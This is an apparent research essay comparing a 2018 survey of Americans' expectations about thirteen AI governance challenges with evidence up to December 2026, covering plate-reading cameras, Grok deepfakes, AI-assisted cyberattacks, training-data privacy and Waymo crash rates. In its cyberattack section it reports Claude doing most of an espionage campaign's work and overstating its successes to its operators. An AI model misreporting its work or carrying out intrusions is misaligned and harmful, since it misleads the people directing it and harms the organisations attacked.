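# Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey: American forecasts of thirteen AI governance challenges and how they stand in December 2026

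## What the survey asked, what Americans answered, and how to read the numbers

AI governance is the work of steering how people build and use artificial intelligence, through laws, technical standards, treaties and companies' own rules. Voters in democracies have some say in it, so what they expect AI to do matters. Before 2018, most pollsters asked about one AI problem at a time, such as autonomous weapons or facial recognition, and their differing wording made the answers hard to compare. In a single 2018 survey, Baobao Zhang, then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Allan Dafoe, who directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, asked Americans the same questions about thirteen AI governance challenges, meaning problems that AI may cause and that companies and governments may have to manage. They published the results in *Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe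 2019).

Zhang and Dafoe asked how likely each challenge was to affect large numbers of people within ten years. That period ends in June 2028, about eighteen months after December 2026. Many of the answers can already be compared with events, but the comparison requires some care about what the answers were.

### Who answered, and what they read

YouGov, a polling company that surveys a standing online panel, ran the survey from 6 to 14 June 2018. According to *Appendix A* of the results, it interviewed 2,387 people and kept 2,000, chosen so that their mix of gender, age, race and education matched a sample from the 2016 American Community Survey, a large government household survey. It then weighted the answers by those traits, region and 2016 presidential vote so that underrepresented groups counted for more. This is a respectable national sample by the standards of online polling, though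 weighting cannot correct for every difference between panel members and other people, such as the panel members' presumably greater ease with computers.

Zhang and Dafoe also pre-registered their analysis, meaning that they publicly filed their plan for it before they analysed the data. This keeps researchers from searching the answers for whatever pattern looks publishable. In 2019 they described the analysis simply as pre-registered, but in the shorter conference version, *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), they described "nearly all" of it that way.

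Each person saw five of the thirteen challenges, picked at random and shown one at a time in random order, so each challenge has between 738 and 807 sets of answers. Each challenge came with a title and a short explanation. For surveillance, for instance, people read that AI can process text, photos and video from social media, phones and street cameras, and that some worry about governments, companies and employers using it to watch people more closely.

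For each challenge they saw, respondents rated how likely it was to affect large numbers of people in the US in the next ten years, how likely it was to do so around the world, and how important it was for tech companies and governments to manage it carefully.

People answered the two likelihood questions by choosing one of seven probability ranges, and Zhang and Dafoe scored each answer as the midpoint of its range: 2.5% for "less than 5%", 12.5% for 5–20%, 30% for 20–40%, 50% for 40–60%, 70% for 60–80%, 87.5% for 80–95%, and 97.5% for "more than 95%". A challenge's mean likelihood is the average of these midpoints. The importance question had four answers, scored from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important), and a challenge's importance score is the average of these scores. People could also answer "I don't know" to any of the three questions.

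### The answers

The figures below come from Appendix C of the same publication. Each worldwide figure is the US mean plus the difference Zhang and Dafoe report there between the two questions.

| Challenge | Title that people read | Mean likelihood, US (%) | Mean likelihood, worldwide (%) | Importance score (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Prevent AI-assisted surveillance from violating privacy and civil liberties | 69.0 | 71.2 | 2.56 |
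| Digital manipulation | Prevent AI from being used to spread fake and harmful content online | 68.6 | 71.2 | 2.53 |
| Data privacy | Protect data privacy | 66.9 | 68.6 | 2.62 |
| Cyber attacks | Prevent AI cyber attacks against governments, companies, organizations, and individuals | 66.2 | 69.4 | 2.59 |
| Technological unemployment | Guarantee a good standard of living for those who lose their jobs […] | 62.3 | 64.6 | 2.50 |
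| Autonomous vehicles | Make sure autonomous vehicles are safe | 61.8 | 61.1 | 2.56 |
| Disease diagnosis | Accuracy and transparency in AI used for disease diagnosis | 60.4 | 62.5 | 2.52 |
| Value alignment | Make sure AI systems are safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values | 60.4 | 64.0 | 2.55 |
| US-China arms race | Prevent escalation of a U.S.-China AI arms race | 60.3 | 63.3 | 2.52 |
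| Hiring bias | Fairness and transparency in AI used in hiring | 59.8 | 62.3 | 2.54 |
| Criminal justice bias | Fairness and transparency in AI used in criminal justice | 55.6 | 58.1 | 2.53 |
| Critical AI systems failure | Prevent critical AI systems failures | 55.2 | 58.3 | 2.47 |
| Autonomous weapons | Ban the use of lethal autonomous weapons | 54.7 | 62.3 | 2.58 |

Respondents rated four challenges as clearly more likely than the rest: surveillance, digital manipulation (AI used to spread fake and harmful content online), data privacy and cyber attacks. Zhang and Dafoe remark that the media were covering all four widely at the time. Six more have average likelihoods between 59.8% and 62.3%, and the remaining three are around 55%. A rough calculation from the published answers gives each average a sampling error of about two points either way, so the gaps between these groups are probably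 real, but the order within the middle group means very little.

Importance scores for the thirteen challenges differ by at most 0.15 points on a three-point scale, and for every challenge more than half of respondents answered "very important". Answers varied more by age than by challenge. Among Americans aged about 73 and over, 85% called the challenges very important, compared with 40% of those under 38.

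Americans mostly thought the challenges were slightly more likely to affect large numbers of people worldwide than in the US. The worldwide figure was lower only for autonomous vehicles, and that difference is too small to distinguish from zero. The only large gap was for lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control. People thought these were 7.6 percentage points more likely to affect large numbers worldwide than in the US. This challenge ranked last for likelihood in the US but third for importance, which makes sense if people pictured such weapons in other countries' wars and still wanted them banned.

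### One average, taken apart

*Appendix B* lists the full distribution of answers behind each mean. For data privacy in the US, the distribution is as follows.

| Answer | Counted as (%) | Share of people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 2.5 | 2.75 |
| Unlikely | 12.5 | 4.53 |
| Somewhat unlikely | 30 | 7.52 |
| Equally likely as unlikely | 50 | 16.10 |
| Somewhat likely | 70 | 18.81 |
| Likely | 87.5 | 17.00 |
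| Very likely | 97.5 | 20.59 |
| Don't know, or skipped | – | 12.71 |

Multiplying each share by its midpoint, adding the results and dividing by the 87.3% of people who gave an estimate yields 67.65%, but the published mean is 66.9%. The figures differ because Zhang and Dafoe replaced "don't know" and missing answers with the overall mean, as *Appendix A* explains. They don't specify which mean, but it appears to be the average across all thirteen challenges, 61.6%. Using that value for the remaining 12.71% gives 0.873 × 67.65 + 0.127 × 61.6, or 66.9%. This is a reconstruction, but the same method also reproduces the published means for surveillance, critical AI systems failure and autonomous weapons. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe the same rule for a later survey.

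The rule does little harm, but it pulls the average for every challenge toward the middle. Among people who gave an estimate, surveillance averaged 70.3% and autonomous weapons 53.6%, a spread of almost 17 points, compared with 14 in the published results. Depending on the challenge, between 12% and 18% of people gave no estimate for the US. That share was highest for the US-China arms race.

A mean also doesn't show how the answers were distributed. For each of the four leading challenges, the most common answer was "very likely", the band above 95%. For six others, including value alignment and technological unemployment (job loss from automation), it was the middle band. So a mean in the high sixties combines a large group who were nearly certain with others who gave much lower odds, and a mean near 55% comes in large part from people who chose the middle band.

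### Why 69% does not mean 69%

There are several reasons, some stronger than others, not to treat the thirteen means as probabilities and score them like a weather forecaster's predictions.

The midpoints of the scale's seven answers average exactly 50%, so people who tick boxes at random give an average forecast of 50%. Some people surely did tick carelessly. In another part of the questionnaire, Zhang and Dafoe asked a quarter of the sample which products use robotics, and only 68% of them picked industrial robots. People who finished the questionnaire unusually fast or slowly were more likely to skip such obvious answers. But random ticking can only pull a mean toward 50%, so a mean of 69%, or even 55%, requires that the people who were paying attention also answered above 50% on average.

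The scale may also have influenced people who answered carefully. Earlier in the same survey, Zhang and Dafoe used the same seven bands to ask about fifteen global risks, such as food crises and terrorist attacks. The mean answers implied that about eight of the fifteen would occur within ten years, each with a significant negative effect on at least a tenth of the world's population. Zhang and Dafoe offer three explanations: people think the world is in worse shape than it is, they counted fairly mild harm as a "significant negative impact", or they centred their answers on the middle option. Because of this last possibility, they warn that "the likelihoods should not be interpreted literally in the absolute sense". Their warning is about the global risks, but it presumably applies to the AI challenges too, since the scale is the same. Based on the sum of the thirteen US means for those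 challenges, the public again appears to expect eight of them.

The scale also has a floor. Someone who thinks an event has one chance in ten thousand can only tick "less than 5%", which counts as 2.5%, so no challenge could score below 2.5% even if every respondent thought it next to impossible. This matters a great deal for a catastrophe but hardly at all for data privacy.

One challenge on the list was critical AI systems failure, the survey's label for AI accidents in military or infrastructure uses. Its explanation included a worry that such accidents "could cause 10 percent or more of all humans to die". The mean likelihood was 55% for the US and 58% worldwide. But the mean was only 45% for "harmful consequences of AI", one of the fifteen global risks people rated, which includes far milder events. An accident that kills a tenth of humanity would surely count as a harmful consequence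 of AI, so it cannot be the more likely of the two. Respondents were randomly assigned the items they rated, so a difference between the groups is a poor explanation. The charitable reading is that people responded to the title, "Prevent critical AI systems failures", and were thinking of power cuts or hospital breakdowns. If so, 55% is a reasonable estimate of the chance of those smaller failures.

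Zhang and Dafoe found it odd that this item got a lower importance score than value alignment, whose explanation mentions only harms to individuals. They concluded that respondents had marked the catastrophe down because they thought it improbable. They may well be right, but if so, the 55% likelihood recorded on the survey's scale does not reflect what respondents believed.

In forecasting, I think vague wording is generally worse than a bad scale, because no one can correct it later.

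The survey did not define "large numbers of people." Respondents could reasonably have taken it to mean a thousand people, a million or a tenth of the country, so two people who expected exactly the same future could have chosen different probability bands.

Many of the titles also name a policy rather than an event. Someone who puts the chance that "Ban the use of lethal autonomous weapons" will affect many Americans at 70% may expect the weapons to hurt people, a ban to change what the army buys, or just a fight over the question. "Guarantee a good standard of living for those who lose their jobs to automation" could refer to the job losses or to the guarantee. Other items combine two problems, such as the disease diagnosis item, which has a single rating for wrong results and unexplained results. People rating criminal justice bias also read that AI could make "less biased hiring decisions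 than humans", an editing error that evidently came from the hiring item.

Given these problems, the likelihoods are mainly useful for their rough order. Any distortion from the scale applied to all thirteen challenges, so it is fair to conclude that Americans in 2018 thought surveillance and fake content were more likely to affect many people than autonomous weapons were. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Executive summary* calls the findings as a whole "more suggestive than conclusive", and that description fits the likelihoods well.

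### Later surveys

*Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and Curtis, 2021) gives this order some support. It surveyed about 6,050 people in the US, Canada, the UK, Germany and Australia on twelve of the thirteen challenges. The same four ranked highest, and 59% to 61% of respondents said each was likely to affect large numbers of people. These figures are shares of respondents, so they can't be compared with the 69% for surveillance, which is an average probability. The comparable figure from Zhang and Dafoe's survey is the share of respondents who chose any band above 60%, which was similar, at 56% to 59% for the four leading challenges in the US.

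Machine-learning researchers ranked the challenges differently from the public. In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 3,030 they contacted, 524 responded. The survey asked only about importance, so there are no expert likelihood estimates to compare with the public's. Respondents ranked critical AI systems failure among their top five challenges, while the public had ranked it last. They rated the importance of US-China competition at 1.77 out of 3, compared with the public's 2.52.

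Changes in wording make both comparisons less reliable. The item on critical failures now gave a regional power outage of several days or a trillion-dollar market crash as examples, and no longer mentioned the deaths of a tenth of humanity. The China item referred to reducing risks from competition rather than to an arms race. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their phrasing produced the low score, since a researcher may believe in the risk but doubt that "careful management" by companies and governments would help. Where the researchers had studied also seems to have mattered. Those with first degrees from China averaged 2.26 on this item, compared with 1.59 for those with first degrees from Europe.

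By autumn 2026 pollsters were asking about more extreme risks. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A majority (53%) expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

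The 73% in the Quinnipiac poll cannot be compared with the 12% of Zhang and Dafoe's respondents who expected in 2018 that advanced AI would turn out "extremely bad, possibly human extinction". The 73% measures concern, and a person can be very concerned about something they give a 2% chance. The Quinnipiac question also had no ten-year limit, while respondents in 2018 had to pick a single expected outcome. The new poll is good evidence that Americans are uneasy about AI now, but it does not show whether they have revised their estimates for the thirteen challenges.

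### Two tests: reach and harm

The 2018 questions lacked the definition needed to judge the answers against events, so this report uses two tests of its own. A different threshold may lead to different verdicts.

A challenge passes the reach test if the AI use or problem named in the item already touches at least about a million people. It passes the stricter harm test if there is good evidence that the damage named in the item has happened to at least about a million people. Hiring bias, for example, would pass the reach test if employers ran a million applications through AI screening. To pass the harm test, it would need good evidence that biased screening had wronged about a million applicants. That evidence is much harder to get, partly because rejected applicants seldom learn why they were rejected.

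The threshold of a million people is a judgement call. It is about 0.3% of the US population, which is low for "large numbers", but a much higher threshold would exclude problems that most people would call widespread. Where a title names a policy, both tests apply to the problem behind it. For autonomous weapons, that means the weapons and the people they hurt, and for technological unemployment, it means the lost jobs. Both tests apply first to the US, because the US mean likelihoods are quoted most often, and then to the world wherever the answer differs.

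The deadline for both is June 2028. Passes recorded by December 2026 are final, and the remaining challenges have eighteen months left to pass.

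## Surveillance, fake content, cyberattacks and data privacy, judged from recorded cases

Many court files, disciplinary records, regulators' decisions and company incident reports now document all four challenges that Americans rated most likely in 2018. These records can show that something happened, and sometimes how many people it affected. They are poor evidence of how often it happens, because a case is recorded only if someone notices it and has a reason to report it. They also often leave AI's role unclear. For example, someone who loses money to a caller with a familiar voice seldom learns whether software produced the voice.

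### Surveillance

For surveillance, the damage to look for is the violation of privacy and civil liberties.

The most extensive American example is the camera network of Flock Safety, a company in Atlanta. Its roadside cameras read the licence plate of every passing vehicle and record its other visible features. Rankin and Lauer (2026), in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*, reported for the Associated Press that thousands of police agencies in 49 states can search the results across jurisdictions. Young Americans for Liberty, which campaigns against the cameras, says Flock told the Washington Post in August 2026 that it had more than 120,000 cameras making about 20 billion scans a month. The country has roughly 290 million registered vehicles, so that is around 70 scans per vehicle per month, which is enough on its own for surveillance to pass the reach test.

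AI does more here than read license plates. According to TechSpot (2026), Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology told reporters that police can search Flock's footage by keyword and for people, and that the Border Patrol uses AI to pick out "suspicious" driving patterns.

Police credit the cameras with finding missing people and tracking suspects in violent crimes, including a fatal shooting at Brown University. But The Washington Post found nearly 50 officers charged with or accused of using them for unauthorised searches, often for partners, former partners or relatives. In August the police department in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees over misuse it discovered through an audit tool. The tool was optional, so departments that never switched it on could have had the same problem without knowing. The Post's count is therefore a minimum, and the true number is unknown.

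Federal judges disagree about whether the ordinary, authorised use of the cameras violates anyone's rights. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant for a search, but watching a car on a public road has not traditionally counted as one. In January 2026 Judge Mark Davis upheld the cameras in Norfolk, Virginia, but warned that such surveillance "could become too intrusive", as WHRO (2026) reported. In October Judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma, who thought it had become too intrusive, threw out evidence from a deputy's search. The deputy had looked up a car, apparently just because it had a California plate, and received a month of its movements, with more than fifty sightings in several states. Flock expects a higher court to reverse the decision, according to Constantin (2026) in *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was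 unconstitutional*. In November Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive and refused to suppress evidence from a similar search, as Sanders (2026) describes in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*.

The Supreme Court has not ruled on plate cameras, but in June 2026 it held that police carry out a search when they obtain a person's phone location data from Google. It left open whether the warrant in that case was valid, as the law firm Paul Weiss notes. In *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (2026), the law professor Matthew Tokson argues that recent cases suggest warrantless plate searches are unconstitutional too. The comparison with phone data is imperfect because a phone goes almost everywhere its owner goes, while a camera records a car only as it passes, but it becomes closer as Flock installs more cameras.

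Immigration agents also identify people by their faces. Mobile Fortify, an app used by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). A lawsuit described by Biometric Update alleges that agents have used the app more than 100,000 times since about June 2025, that people cannot decline to be scanned, and that DHS keeps the images for 15 years. A similar app exists for local police who work on behalf of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) under a programme with about 1,300 participating agencies, according to NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*. DHS says its methods are constitutional. Its secretary, Markwayne Mullin, has acknowledged that the department used face recognition on protesters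 and recognised some of them from earlier protests in another state.

Mobile Fortify's hundred thousand scans are well short of a million people, so it would pass the reach test only if the test counted everyone whose picture it searches. Courts have begun to limit what police may do with a face recognition match. In November a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that a match alone cannot justify an arrest, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

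Agencies can also buy data that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to get. ICE signed a no-bid contract in 2025 that included Webloc, a location-tracking tool, and cancelled a briefing for Congress on its data purchases the day before it was due, according to Senator Chris Van Hollen. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general had found ICE's earlier purchases illegal, and that programme closed in 2023, as Biometric Update reports. The FBI has also resumed buying location data and has not disclosed how often it does so, according to Tech Newsday's *FBI resumes buying Americans’ location data from brokers for investigations*. These purchases become more relevant to the survey item as agencies link their records, although location data is not itself AI. ICE is linking its data systems and has 12 AI applications in use, according to Kimery (2026), in *ICE builds common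 data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands*.

Outside the US, the best-documented case is Xinjiang in western China. For *China's Algorithms of Repression*, Human Rights Watch (2019) reverse-engineered a police app connected to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that combines records from checkpoints, cameras and phones and flags people for investigation. According to Chinese government documents published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019, the platform listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official name for the internment camps. Xinjiang has about 25 million inhabitants, including more than 11 million Uyghurs, who are the main target. This case passes the harm test worldwide. The surveillance began before the survey,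 so anyone who gave this challenge a high worldwide likelihood was partly describing something that was already happening.

It is unresolved whether surveillance in the US has harmed more than a million people. The recorded misuse involves dozens of officers, and the total would be that high only if routinely collecting everyone's movements is itself a violation. Judge Hill's phrase "indiscriminate mass surveillance" suggests that it is, although the ruling covered only one deputy's search. An appeal in the Norfolk case was before the Fourth Circuit in April, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that filed a brief in it. The court's decision could settle the question for several states before the deadline.

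Politics could also shrink the network. The campaign group Secure Justice counts 214 cities and counties that have dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026, according to TechSpot. Flock says that its new city contracts outnumber losses by about ten to one. The company has promised to require a case number for every police search by 1 January and to cut standard storage from 30 days to seven. Robert Frommer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, called the changes "window dressing" because officers, not judges, would still decide whom to look up. A revived bill in Congress would require explicit authorisation for federal biometric systems (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*).

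### Fake content

On digital manipulation, respondents read that governments, private groups and individuals had used AI "to harm or manipulate internet users", for instance with bots that spread false news stories, audio and video. The best evidence of harm concerns fake sexual content, though most respondents probably thought of politics.

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X discovered that its built-in chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photographs on request. In *Grok floods X with sexualized images*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2026) examined a sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Its definition of sexualised images included people in swimwear. The Center did not see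 users' requests, so it could not tell how many images were photographs of real people altered without their consent. X restricted the feature in January after regulators in several countries intervened.

Estimates of the number of victims come from surveys. UNICEF (2026), in *Deepfake abuse is abuse*, used surveys in 11 countries to estimate that at least 1.2 million children had their images turned into sexual deepfakes in the previous year. In the US, the child-protection organisation Thorn (2025) surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People*, and about 6% said that someone had made such an image of them. The country has about 34 million people of that age, so 6% would be about two million. Online surveys overstate rare experiences when some respondents answer carelessly, and even a few such respondents in a hundred would inflate this figure considerably. However,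 the estimate also leaves out everyone over 20. Fake content passes the harm test worldwide and probably in the US.

Fraud adds financial losses to the record, though fewer known victims. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its report on 2025. It recorded about 22,000, with losses of about $893 million, out of nearly $21 billion lost to all the internet crime reported to it. The count includes only cases in which the victim complained and mentioned AI. It would omit a cloned voice that the victim never recognized as fake, and it may include scams that victims wrongly attributed to AI.

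Spending on AI-generated political ads is easier to document than the harm they do. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (Nieman Lab, 2026) reports a count of what campaigns and their allies spent in the 2026 midterm elections, which was more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024. At normal advertising prices, that is enough to reach far more than a million viewers. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70% of which did not disclose it, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Fortune, 2026). But not all of these ads deceived viewers about anything important. They ranged from substitutes for stock footage, such as a generated picture of a factory, to an invented monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas.

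Two studies give some reason to doubt that deceptive deepfakes changed votes. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) showed more than 5,000 Americans an invented political scandal in different formats. The fake video fooled people about as often as the same story in text or audio. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that half of the deepfakes, which came from elections around the world, had no deceptive purpose. They judged that the makers of the deceptive ones could have produced similar content cheaply without AI.

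Conversation seems to persuade people more than video does. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had Americans discuss the 2024 election with a chatbot instructed to argue for one candidate. The chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points toward her on a 100-point scale. That is a large effect for political persuasion, but the participants had agreed to talk to the chatbot, whereas most people who see political advertising would rather not see it.

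Since May 2026 the federal Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The law may reduce the number of new victims, but a challenge that has already met the test still counts as having met it. Evidence on how fake content affects votes will probably still be thin at the June 2028 deadline, because the next presidential election is five months later.

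### Cyberattacks

The item on cyberattacks mentioned stealing information, shutting down power grids and hospital networks, and targeted phishing (messages that trick a particular person into giving up a password or money).

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making a handful of decisions. Claude's reports to its operators also overstated its successes, for example by listing stolen credentials that did not work. Anthropic has the logs, but it also has an interest in being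 seen as the company that catches such attacks, and some security researchers complained that it had released too little technical detail for others to check its account.

A state intelligence service could have attacked thirty organisations without AI by using more staff. AI gave it cheaper labour. Most AI-written phishing could also have been done by people at greater expense. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent test emails to 101 volunteers. Emails produced entirely by AI got 54% of recipients to click, the same share as emails by human experts, while generic ones got 12%.

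AI made more of a difference for attackers with little skill. Amazon's security team reported in February 2026 that a Russian-speaking person or small group with limited technical ability had used commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries within about five weeks. The intruders mostly gave up on well-defended targets. Anthropic disclosed an earlier case in August 2025, in which one criminal used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies, and then demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. A skilled criminal could already have carried out each step without AI, but these attackers probably could not have worked at that scale without it, so it is fair to say that AI made both cases possible.

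The case with the most potential victims is also the most disputed. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, reported in February 2026 that a hacker had used Claude to take about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government agencies, including material connected to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the figure cannot be a count of living people. If Gambit is right, this theft alone would pass the harm test for the world, but the evidence is not yet good enough because Mexico's tax authority and its electoral institute said they had found no sign of a break-in.

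Email makes it less doubtful that these attacks reach many people. For *Half the Spam in Your Inbox Is Generated by AI*, the security company Barracuda (2025) and academic researchers ran software that detects AI-written text on unwanted messages caught by Barracuda's filters. They estimated that by April 2025 AI was writing 51% of the spam and 14% of the messages that impersonated a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. Detectors make mistakes, and most spam is advertising rather than an attack. But criminals send so much fraudulent email that even a share far below 14% would reach more than a million Americans.

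Official assessments have mostly described AI as a tool that speeds up cyberattacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (2025), in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, expected it to make parts of an intrusion faster and more effective, and to widen the gap between organisations that keep up and those that do not. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which an international group of experts wrote for governments, found in February that criminals and state groups were actively using AI, but identified no attack that AI had carried out from start to finish without people. That finding is now ten months old and may be out of date, given how quickly AI is changing. In April Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations so that they could repair flaws in their software before attackers had comparable tools.

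Harm in the US therefore remains unproved, and this verdict is the most likely of the four to change by June 2028. A single theft of a million Americans' records would be enough to change it if investigators could show that AI did a substantial part of the work. Criminals stole records on that scale many times before they had AI, so the harder part is proving AI's role, which usually depends on an AI company finding the attacker in its own logs and choosing to disclose it.

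### Data privacy

Zhang and Dafoe's data privacy item is narrower than its title. It covers the "vast amounts of personal data" used to train AI, such as medical records, social media posts and financial transactions, and the worry that companies collect, use and store this data without protecting people's privacy.

Almost everyone who uses the internet probably has personal data in some AI training set. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined 0.1% of CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images gathered from the web to train AI. They found passports, credit cards and job applications belonging to identifiable people, and estimated that the full collection includes hundreds of millions of images with faces or other personal details. For *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read the privacy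 policies of six large American chatbot developers. All six appeared to train on customers' conversations by default, so customers who don't want this have to find the setting to opt out.

Authorities disagree about whether companies may train AI on personal data. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, partly for training ChatGPT on such data without an adequate legal basis, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. In May 2025 a court in Cologne, Germany, refused to stop Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, from training on adults' public posts. The US has no general federal privacy law. In a copyright suit brought by the New York Times and other publishers, a federal judge in January 2026 upheld an order that OpenAI give the publishers' lawyers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The users were not part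 of the dispute and presumably had not expected lawyers to read what they typed.

Conversations with chatbots have also leaked. In August 2025 Forbes reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations, because pressing the "share" button published them on the open web. Early in 2026 the technology site 404 Media reported that a security researcher could access about 300 million messages, some of them about suicide, from more than 25 million users of Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes questions to other companies' models.

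Twenty-five million is well above the threshold, but the case is not recorded as a pass for harm, for two reasons. The app had stored those messages badly rather than trained on them, which puts the case at the edge of what the item describes. The researcher also reported the flaw, and nobody has shown that anyone malicious found it first. Exposure of this kind is a real loss, but it is closer to a risk of damage than to actual damage.

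Training's effect on privacy is even harder to assess. Training spreads personal details across billions of numbers inside a model, where they mostly stay. But Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, got ChatGPT to reproduce real people's contact details from its training data. A person whose details appeared in a stranger's conversation would have no way of knowing, and could not easily show that they came from the model rather than from an ordinary web search.

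Data privacy passes the reach test by a wider margin than any other challenge on the list. It also passed the harm test years ago if using personal data without meaningful consent is itself a harm. This report uses a stricter standard, which requires evidence of damage to the people concerned, and data privacy has not met it. It would do so if, before June 2028, criminals were shown to have exploited a large leak, or a final court judgment found that training on people's data without permission had wronged them.

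## Driverless cars, job loss, diagnosis and bias, judged from statistics and trials

For the next five challenges, which Americans rated between 56% and 62% likely, researchers can estimate what would have happened without AI. They can compare driverless cars with human drivers on similar streets, employment with its earlier trend, doctors who use AI with doctors who don't, and applicants or defendants with others who differ from them mainly in race or sex. These comparisons support firmer verdicts than a collection of cases because they can show that a suspected harm is small or absent. A disciplinary file, for example, can establish that an officer misused a camera, but not how much similar misconduct there would have been without cameras. The comparisons do depend on the baseline, which is the subject of most of the disputes below.

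### Driverless cars

Nearly all the American evidence concerns Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo operated in 15 US cities in October 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*) and gave about 15 million rides in 2025. It gave 1.53 million rides in California alone in September 2026, according to state data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Even allowing for repeat customers, that many rides is enough to pass the reach test.

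*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the latest peer-reviewed safety comparison. It found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries over 56.7 million miles without a human driver than human drivers would have had. Waymo produced the study and has since extended its method to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. Over that distance, Waymo counts 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. That is roughly 180 crashes instead of about 1,020, a reduction of 82%.

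Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police records for the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It then raises the estimate because federal researchers estimate that drivers never report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be smaller, but still 74%.

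The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reached a similar result with a different method. Its study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), now submitted to a journal, uses the crash reports that federal rules require from driverless car companies. It counts only crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 900,509 in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower. For injury crashes alone, the rates were 0.28 and 1.49 per million miles, a reduction of 81%. The human injury rate in this study is less than half the one Waymo used, yet the two estimated reductions are almost identical. I find this agreement more persuasive than either figure alone.

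Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 3% higher in Austin, where the sample contained only two Waymo crashes.

Both studies rely on mileage that Waymo supplies. Many of its cars also drive with nobody inside to hurt, including 31 of the 64 vehicles in the IIHS sample. Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag fired were also 82% rarer. This answers the second objection well. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes a third, that researchers can calculate crash rates only for companies that publish their mileage. Nobody has a good answer to it, and we can therefore infer very little about Waymo's competitors from its record.

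Crash rates also miss dangerous driving that hurts no one. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways, which both comparisons leave out. The state's motor vehicle department said that three cars had driven into closed construction zones and that another had tried to get past a police car slowing the traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Days later Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles to correct how they handle closed lanes and police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). It had already recalled nearly 4,000 in June over construction zones.

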